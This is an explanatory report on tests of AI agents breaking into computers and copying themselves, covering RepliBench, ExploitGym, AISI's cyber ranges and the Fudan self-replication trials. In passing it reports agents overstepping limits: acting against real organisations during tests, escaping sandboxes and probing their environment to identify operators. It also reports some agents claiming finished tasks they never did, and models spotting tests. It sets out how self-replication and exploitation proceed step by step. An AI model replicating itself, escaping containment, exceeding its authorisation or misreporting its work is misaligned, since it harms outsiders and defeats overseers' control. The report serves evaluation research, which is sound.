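# AI agents that break into computers or copy themselves in tests: what the results show and how they are interpreted

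## What is being tested, and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2023, AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups have tested whether AI systems can break into computers, copy themselves onto other machines, or do both without human help. The first systems failed at almost everything beyond simple tasks. In 2026 several trials succeeded from start to finish, though against targets that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and some tests accidentally reached real organisations. Researchers disagree about what these results mean outside the laboratory and how much of them to publish.

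The worry behind the tests is that an AI agent could become hard to contain. An operator can stop a misbehaving program by shutting down the machine it runs on. But once the program has spread to other machines, someone has to disable every copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It can write a command but cannot run it, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it cannot break into a computer on its own. The harness, the software around the model, runs the commands, provides tools and memory, and calls the model in a loop. It gives the model a goal and the kinds of action available, and the model replies with the next action. The harness carries out that action, for example on a command line (a text window for controlling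 a computer) or in a web browser, and adds the outcome to what the model reads in the next round. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck.

An agent is the model and the harness together. Many papers write "scaffold" where others write "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a conference where one of its writers heard many explanations of the two words and could not reconcile them.

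A test of an AI agent measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, and a different harness can change the score a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a standard set of software-repair tasks to compare plain harnesses with the best ones that outside developers had built. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. So a claim that a model cannot do a task usually means that it failed with one particular harness.

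### Where the weights are

The model itself is a set of files of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The files are large but manageable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that Air and colleagues tested, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre graphics processors that rent for five to eight dollars an hour. Smaller models in the same study needed only one processor.

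Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The main Claude and GPT models are closed. Their makers keep the weights on company servers, and customers send text in and get text back. An agent built on a closed model may have its harness on a customer's laptop. It could copy its harness and instructions to a second machine, but the copy would still have to call the company's servers for every step, and the company could cut it off by closing an account. To make a copy that runs independently, the agent or a person would first have to steal the weights.

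An open-weight model removes that obstacle. The weights may already be on the machine where the agent is working, and if not, they are on a public website. The developer cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

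Researchers who want to test a closed model on copying itself therefore use stand-in replication, in which they put an open-weight model's files within the agent's reach and tell it to install them. A success shows that the agent can do the installation, which is a real part of the problem, but the model left running is a different one and may be much weaker.

These tests normally take place in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it. Sandboxes vary in how fully they confine an agent. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which institute it was running at, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

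### The parts of self-replication

Self-replication, in most of this research, means that an agent starts a working copy of itself, both model and harness, which then runs independently of the original. AISI divides the problem into four parts:

- **Obtaining the weights.** This is easy for an open-weight model, and for a closed one it means theft.
- **Obtaining a computer able to run them.** The agent can rent one, which takes money and an account, and often an identity check. Or it can break into one. An ordinary office machine will rarely do, since a large model needs graphics processors with plenty of memory.
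- **Installing a working copy.** The agent has to transfer the files, set up the software that runs the model, and start the harness.
- **Keeping it running.** The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and administrators who notice it.

Air and colleagues divided the problem differently, into hacking and copying. Copying includes the weights, the harness and the instructions. They counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests. That is a sensible endpoint for a laboratory trial, but it doesn't show how long the copy would last on a machine whose owner was looking for it.

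Results depend heavily on whether a study tests the parts separately or in sequence. The full sequence is a long-horizon task, meaning one with many steps that depend on each other, and each step adds another chance to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the four parts 60% of the time, the parts are independent, and any failure ends the attempt. It then completes all four in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, of its attempts. The true figure might be higher, because real agents can retry and recover, or lower, if one part is much harder than the rest. Scores on the separate parts are not enough to determine which.

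Some studies report pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. Anthropic contrasts this with the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the two diverge quickly as the number of attempts grows. An agent that succeeds once in fifteen tries has a pass@10 of about 50%, while its chance of ten successes in a row is almost zero. Pass@10 may well be the relevant number for an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it is little help in judging an agent that gets one chance before someone notices.

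### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The tests grew out of the idea that AI systems may at some point be very dangerous, and that someone should check them before release. Beth Barnes gave this motive in *Crash Testing GPT-4*. In 2022 and 2023 she led a small evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with keeping advanced AI under control. The team, which has since become the non-profit METR, was thinking mainly of models that might try to seize power on their own.

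ARC Evals chose to test for replication for two reasons. It argued that if a badly behaved system could also copy itself and resist shutdown, there would be no easy way to put an upper limit on the damage. A finding that a model cannot replicate by itself would also be useful, because it is a short safety argument that outsiders can test, unlike the claim that the model has good intentions.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named the ability being tested "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, whether by freelance work or crime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and harness on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

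This is much more than copying. An agent that copies itself onto a machine researchers have given it has shown part of one item on that list. But ARA requires less than AISI's four parts in one respect, because it leaves out stealing the weights. Kinniment and colleagues left this out deliberately because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody had already leaked or stolen the model, in which case the agent might have its own weights from the start.

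In an early test, OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before its release, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. In a well-known episode from the testing, GPT-4 turned to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. According to the fuller record cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone, but people often tell the episode as a story of machine cunning.

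For their 2023 report, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each one 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from searching a computer's files for a password to downloading a small language model and retraining it to handle longer texts. The team chose tasks it judged easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them would probably not be capable of ARA.

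The agents solved only the easiest tasks. One agent was told to obtain a particular student's login with a deceptive email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted all mail). It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Another agent was told to make sure that its own harness would always restart after a crash. It guessed wrong about where the harness was, then issued a command that would have shut the harness down if it had been on that machine.

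The team concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but declined to say the same of the next generation. Better harnesses, larger models or fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, might help. The results gave a hint that fine-tuning does, since the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more tasks than the pre-release version.

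A year later the results had hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 0% in 100 trials on replication and adaptation tasks, although the model completed some substeps. In one task, the agent received access to a cloud account and had to get an open-source language model running there, which is close to what counts as success in later trials. But on RepliBench, AISI's collection of tests for the separate parts of self-replication, the best score rose from under 5% for the models of early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

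### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Those figures measure capability, which is what an agent can do when someone tells it to and equips it. Propensity is how readily an agent does something that nobody told it to do. The two need separate evidence, but the terms in use do not always distinguish them. AISI defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves without explicit prompting, which is a matter of propensity, but its self-replication scores come from tasks that evaluators set and so measure capability. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous copying by December 2025.

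Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add monitoring. An evaluator who leaves these safeguards in place may learn only that the model refuses, so capability studies tend to override refusals or leave the refused runs out of the count. In the 2023 email task, human overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues said they were testing the agents' ability, not their "inclination". They also wanted some idea of what a model might do if it had never learned to refuse, or if malicious people had retrained it.

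This reasoning is hard to fault for open-weight models, because users can strip out the safeguards quickly and cheaply. A test that leaves them on measures an obstacle that a determined attacker will not face. The reasoning needs more care for closed models, because the company's safeguards still apply to users. Air and colleagues ran closed models partly to forecast how well open-weight models will do as they catch up. Leaving out refusals makes sense for that purpose, but the resulting rate is a bad guide to what happens when a customer asks today's product to break into a server.

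Counting refusals changes how the two models compare. In runs without a refusal, GPT-5.4 produced a working stand-in copy in 12 of 36 (33%), and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy with its own weights in 16 of 48 (also 33%). When refusals are included, the success rates fall to 12 of 82 (15%) for GPT-5.4 and 16 of 59 (27%) for Qwen3.6-27B.

There is also no standard correction for refusals, because refusal rates can differ widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs against its first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. The wording of the task also varied between runs, and if a model refuses some wordings more than others, the runs left after dropping refusals are not a fair sample. Dropping refusals is then only a rough substitute for testing a model that has no safeguards.

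Even with every safeguard off, a test shows only the most that a model did, which may be less than the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated capability a lower bound, and adds that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A failure is even weaker evidence, because a better harness or a larger budget might have turned it into a success. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

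### Kinds of evidence

Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than benchmarks or staged trials. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with their attacks.

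In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker must break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | An agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises | Particular skills | Whether the agent can combine them |
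| Copying trial | Researchers give an agent access to a machine and tell it to copy itself | The agent can install a working copy | Whether it could have obtained the machine |
| Break-in-and-copy trial | The agent must first break into a machine that researchers made vulnerable | The agent can complete the whole sequence | Whether it would succeed against defended systems |
| Contained worm | Researchers let a self-copying agent spread through a closed network | How far and how fast it spreads there | Whether a real network resembles the closed one |
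| Accident during testing | An agent under test acts on real outsiders | Agents can take harmful steps that nobody sanctioned | How often this would happen in ordinary use |
| Attack by criminals or states | People use AI in a real intrusion | Attackers find the tools worth using | How much the AI did without them |

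## Break-in tests on benchmarks and simulated networks

Some tests ask an agent to break into computers without also asking it to copy anything. They use puzzles written for the purpose, known flaws in real software, or simulated company networks where the agent must complete many steps in order. The best models can now solve nearly all of the older puzzles. In November 2026 one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also completed the hardest network AISI had built in all 12 attempts.

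### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to score because the agent succeeds only by submitting the hidden text. Cybench is a set of 40 such tasks from recent professional-level competitions, according to *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that run on open-weight models. The tasks cover several branches of security and levels of difficulty. In each one, the agent examines the files it receives, runs commands and adjusts to the results.

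*ExploitBench* (2026), which introduces a different kind of benchmark, describes capture-the-flag tasks as constructed puzzles with known solutions. Each puzzle has a way in because its author put one there, and the programs tend to be small. A real server may not contain a usable flaw, and an intruder has far more code to search.

By spring 2026, many older benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (working attacks that use a particular flaw). This gap had barely shown in the first comparisons of the two models, because both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

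AISI hit the same ceiling with its own set of self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks, despite a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the 80% task length.

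### Turning a known flaw into an attack

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the *ExploitGym* benchmark from 898 flaws in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 193 from the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 from V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the later fix.

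Triggering a flaw may only crash a program. The agent has to use the flaw to run code that it has no permission to run, because only such code can reach the hidden text. Each task has its own closed environment, but Croxton (2026) reported in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that agents working on ExploitGym at OpenAI got out of theirs in July 2026.

To count as a success, an attack must retrieve the hidden text by using the assigned flaw, not an easier one. A separate AI agent checks this by reading the record of the attempt. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts every time, while the other agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the second judge scored the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's total may be slightly too high.

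In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The researchers turned off the standard defences in the target software, and the AI companies turned off their misuse filters. The last column below shows how many successes the agents repeated with the software's defences back on.

| Model | Retrieved the hidden text by any flaw | Used the assigned flaw (success) | Succeeded again with defences on |
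|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the 898 tasks, but nobody knows how many are solvable, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and there is no complete set of reference solutions. The benchmark counted it as a failure when an agent used a flaw other than the assigned one, although a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. In some of these cases, the agent concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

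Across all seven models, the defences stopped all but 69 of the 369 attacks that had succeeded without them. These defences are passive protections, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, and do not involve anyone watching for an attack. OpenAI's own filters were more effective against the version of GPT-5.5 available to its customers. They blocked 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit.

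Newer models score higher, but the size of the increase is hard to establish. OpenAI described its tests of GPT-6 Astra in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website. This can't be compared directly with the 13% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 was 25.95%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. On 898 tasks, that would be 233 successes, more than the 210 times that GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden text by any means in the original study. A looser scoring rule therefore can't fully explain the difference, and OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts. If OpenAI used the same method for both models, the score rose from about 26% to 42%.

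The age of the flaws may also affect scores. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included accounts of the older ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a separate set of tests on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

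### Many steps in a row

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine such skills. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, where experts planted a chain of weaknesses. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

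In AISI's spring 2026 results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Newer models have since scored higher, but these results still show how much harder a long sequence is than a single task. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest single tasks every time under the 2.5-million-token cap, but failed on The Last Ones in most attempts, even with up to 40 times as many tokens.

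Compounding errors account for much of this difference. An agent that cannot retry and has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of the 32 steps will complete the range in about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). Completing it 30% of the time takes 96.3% reliability at each step, and completing it 60% of the time takes 98.4%, so an improvement too small to notice on a single puzzle can double the completion rate.

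If the agent in this example gets two independent tries at every step, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its completion rate from 3% to 72%. Retries use tokens, so a larger token budget tends to help on long tasks if the agent can recognise a failure and try something else.

The average number of steps also doesn't show how often an agent finishes the range. In mid-2026, the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts.

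### How the budget changes the result

AISI has published a graph of the average number of steps models complete on The Last Ones against the tokens they spend. The token axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of the budget. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the scores of older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, climb steeply past one million tokens. AISI expects that scores would keep rising with budgets above its limit of 100 million tokens.

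ExploitGym found a similar pattern with time limits instead of token limits. When the researchers extended the limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no new successes after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding them well after the second hour. Across these longer runs and the runs of all the other models, 239 tasks were solved by at least one agent.

In an earlier study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular raised the budgets on their private hacking tests. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when the limit went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which corresponds to

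success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens),

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The relation has to break down somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but within the range that AISI tested it means that a score without its budget is close to meaningless.

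Even at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a single attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they run many tasks many times. Irregular proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure falls at first as the token budget grows, because more attempts succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

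### How much a score depends on the test

Some models cannot use a larger budget at all. The evidence comes from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. AISI led the hacking part, in which participants ran two unnamed models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of capture-the-flag tasks.

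One model used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped. The transcripts suggest this was because the model often repeated itself. In 55% of all its attempts it produced nearly the same reasoning twice in a row, and in 29% it repeated an identical action at least three times. The other model tended to give up long before the limit. For both models, the gains from more tokens tailed off before one million. Both were weak by the standards of late 2026, with success rates of around 10% or less on Cybench, so the finding doesn't contradict AISI's curve. But it does mean that a model hitting its limit is poor evidence that the limit caused its failure.

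Luck had a large effect on individual tasks. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of 79 tasks, and the other did so on 39. The uncertainty in the average success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten added little. ExploitGym's single attempt per task is probably enough to estimate the average over 898 tasks, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

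Small choices by the testers also affected the results. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered one model's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to 62%. The two models also did best at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents generally found a way to work without it, but less efficiently. In one case, token use rose 120-fold.

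The exercise also found faults in the tests. An AI scan of the Intercode transcripts found that in about half of all runs, the agent tried to read a file that did not exist, was damaged or had an unexpected format. The scan flagged a lack of internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the environment lacked something the solution required. Without reading the transcripts, a tester would have attributed these failures to the model.

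### A range with no planted route

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert. AISI meant Zero Energy to be harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators, and AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in.

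The agents received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end (a fault in the computing infrastructure cut off a twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

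*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. The run emphasized in headlines, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release.

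Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is the strongest reason to take the result seriously, because a model that only recognised familiar weaknesses should have struggled in a network with no planted weaknesses. OpenAI rates both models "Critical", the top level of its own scale for hacking risk, and AISI said its results support that rating. One criterion for the level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

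A mistake in the network's configuration made the test easier than AISI had intended. The agents could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. They had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI will separate the two situations in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Until then, the 12 out of 12 result is best read as evidence about moving through a network after getting in.

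AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no forgotten old equipment. This could make an attack easier or harder, since a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search. The agents had no internet access. AISI had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test used the internet to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses that incident.

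OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the model. Open-weight models offer less protection, and the best of them are not far behind the best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model that Moonshot released in October with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest range.

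### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy comes closest to having active defences, because its protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched the network and responded to the agents. ExploitGym's defences made attacks harder without reacting to them. AISI said in its spring results that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Neither AISI's published Zero Energy results nor ExploitGym's measure whether an agent could avoid detection or stay in a network after being detected.

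The absence of defenders matters most on long tasks, because the agent depends on retries there. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, with two tries at each, completes 72% of its attempts if a failed try only uses up tokens. If each failed try also has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out, the completion rate drops to about 40%. The 20% is an invented figure, and a careful agent might set off fewer alerts. But a larger token budget could give the agent more chances to be detected when a defender is responding.

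## Copying tests that involve no break-in

Copying tests start where break-in tests usually end, with the agent in control of a machine. Researchers give the agent a machine, or leave one open to it, and check whether it can get a copy of itself running. Fairly weak open-weight models did this in 2024, and the dispute since then has mostly been about what the result means.

### The skills one at a time

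In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published *RepliBench*, which tests the parts of self-replication separately. They worked backwards from the outcome, much as engineers do when they trace how a plant could fail. They listed what an agent must do to replicate, then what each of those things requires, and went on until every item was small enough to test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families. (One AISI page prints "201" families, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the "20", and the blog post on the benchmark, AISI's *RepliBench*, gives 65 tasks in its text but 86 in a caption.)

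The tasks cover all four of AISI's parts. In one family of tasks, the agent has to sign up with a simulated cloud company that runs checks by email and text message. In another, it has to get a set of weights past security measures of varying strength. The task closest to actual self-replication requires the agent to install a model and a harness on other machines in a network, then tests whether the copy can do the same.

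The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 on the hardest variants of the tasks. The models did well when they had a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transfer. They could get model weights out of systems with simple security, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

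Every model failed the identity check, which financial services use to confirm who a customer is. The forged ID cards were often crude drawings. The models also struggled to set up a copy that would keep running, and to get weights past more realistic defences. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

AISI presents the benchmark as a source of evidence that a model *cannot* replicate. If every task is a necessary step, a model that fails one cannot complete the whole process. But according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

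Whether each step is necessary also depends on the route. An agent running on open weights does not need to steal them, and a human accomplice could pass the identity check for it. Black and colleagues allow for this, and warn that autonomous replication could soon emerge if models improve in the remaining areas or have human help.

### What 50% at pass@10 means

A pass@10 score looks much better than the chance of success on a single attempt. Call that single-attempt chance *p*. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so

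pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

If tries are independent, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per try (*p*). If replication takes five independent steps and the agent has a pass@10 of 50% on each, it completes all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This assumes that the agent gets ten tries at every step and can tell when one has worked. With a single try at each step, its chance is about one in 740,000 (0.067⁵).

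By the same formula, the agent would need a pass@10 of 87% on each of the five steps to complete them all half the time. That corresponds to a success rate of 18.5% per attempt. A less than threefold increase in the per-attempt success rate would therefore raise the share of sequences completed from 3% to 50%.

In practice, attempts are often not independent. If a model always solves half of the variants in a family and never solves the other half, its average pass@10 and its single-attempt success rate are both 50%, because extra attempts don't help. Most families probably fall between this case and full independence. A pass@10 of 50% averaged over a family is therefore compatible with a single-attempt rate from 6.7% to 50%.

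Refusals are one reason for this. AISI saw some models notice that they were in a simulation and then refuse to do the task, and others skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. If something in the task triggers the refusal, the model may well refuse all ten times. Other failures look more like chance, and a new attempt may avoid them. For example, some models ended their runs early despite instructions not to, and some reported finishing a task without having taken any action. Outside a test, a failed attempt can also make the next one less likely to succeed, as when a company closes an account after a suspicious sign-up.

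The steps also depend on each other. A model's skill at diagnosing errors, for example, probably affects its success at several steps. In the extreme case, the same half of all runs succeed at every step, and the overall rate is 50% instead of 3%. Dependence can also lower the rate, because the agent in a real sequence has to build on whatever it left behind in the previous step, while a benchmark can start each task from a clean set-up. If each of the five steps has a 50% success rate, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

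### Later RepliBench results

Success rates on RepliBench rose from under 5% to over 60%, but these figures cover only 11 of its 20 task families. According to AISI, two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These rates cannot be compared with the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a count of the task families in which it scored above 50% at pass@10.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies on other machines and to keep access to them. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. AISI does not appear to have published newer RepliBench results. If it has not, the public scores predate all the models that completed its cyber ranges in 2026 and are a poor guide to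 what current agents can do.

### The Fudan trials

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested copying from start to finish, although on a much shorter sequence. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They told each agent in one sentence to start a running copy of itself on the same machine, without explaining how, and nobody helped during the trial. A trial counted as a success only if the copy had its own model and harness, both running separately from the originals.

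The Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10, and neither model ever refused. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each success rate. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and from about 19% to 81% for Llama, so the models' true success rates may be closer than these scores.

In three of the failed trials, the weaker agent, based on Llama, did not know how to replicate. In one of these, it did not realise that the copy needed a running model, and kept trying to get a response from a harness that had none. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down its own model, which ended the run.

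The test conditions favoured the agent. The machine had eight data-centre graphics processors, enough to run two complete systems at once, and the agent started in a folder that held its weights, its harness and the programs for launching both. It therefore began with two of AISI's four parts, the weights and a computer able to run them. It had to do the third, installation, and the trials did not measure the fourth, how long the copy would last. Switching off the machine would have stopped both the original and the copy. In earlier trials the team had seen an agent copy itself to a second machine over a local network, but for safety the team moved the trials to one isolated machine, where it measured the success rates.

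The team ran a larger and somewhat harder version the next year, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The agent had to copy itself into a second container, a closed-off environment that behaves much like a separate machine. It first had to obtain the container by signing in to a service with credentials from its instructions. It then had to transfer its files, work out which software was missing, and start the copy. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting, and the trial succeeded if the copy replied.

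Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in seven. In places, the paper's text gives the totals as thirty models from eight families and nine successful systems, but its table lists 32 models from nine families. The two newest models in the table, both from DeepSeek, account for the difference in models and families. The team probably added them late, and if both succeeded, they also explain the difference between nine and eleven successful models.

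Models with as few as 14 billion parameters succeeded. A model of that size can run on a good personal computer. The paper gives the success rate at that size as 10% in one place and 30% in another. Both figures may be right, because the study included two models of about that size.

More capable models generally succeeded more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was about 0.69, and no model that scored below 39 replicated itself. Pan and colleagues describe this score as a threshold above which the ability emerges. The threshold may be less sharp than it appears, since an agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten trials about 60% of the time.

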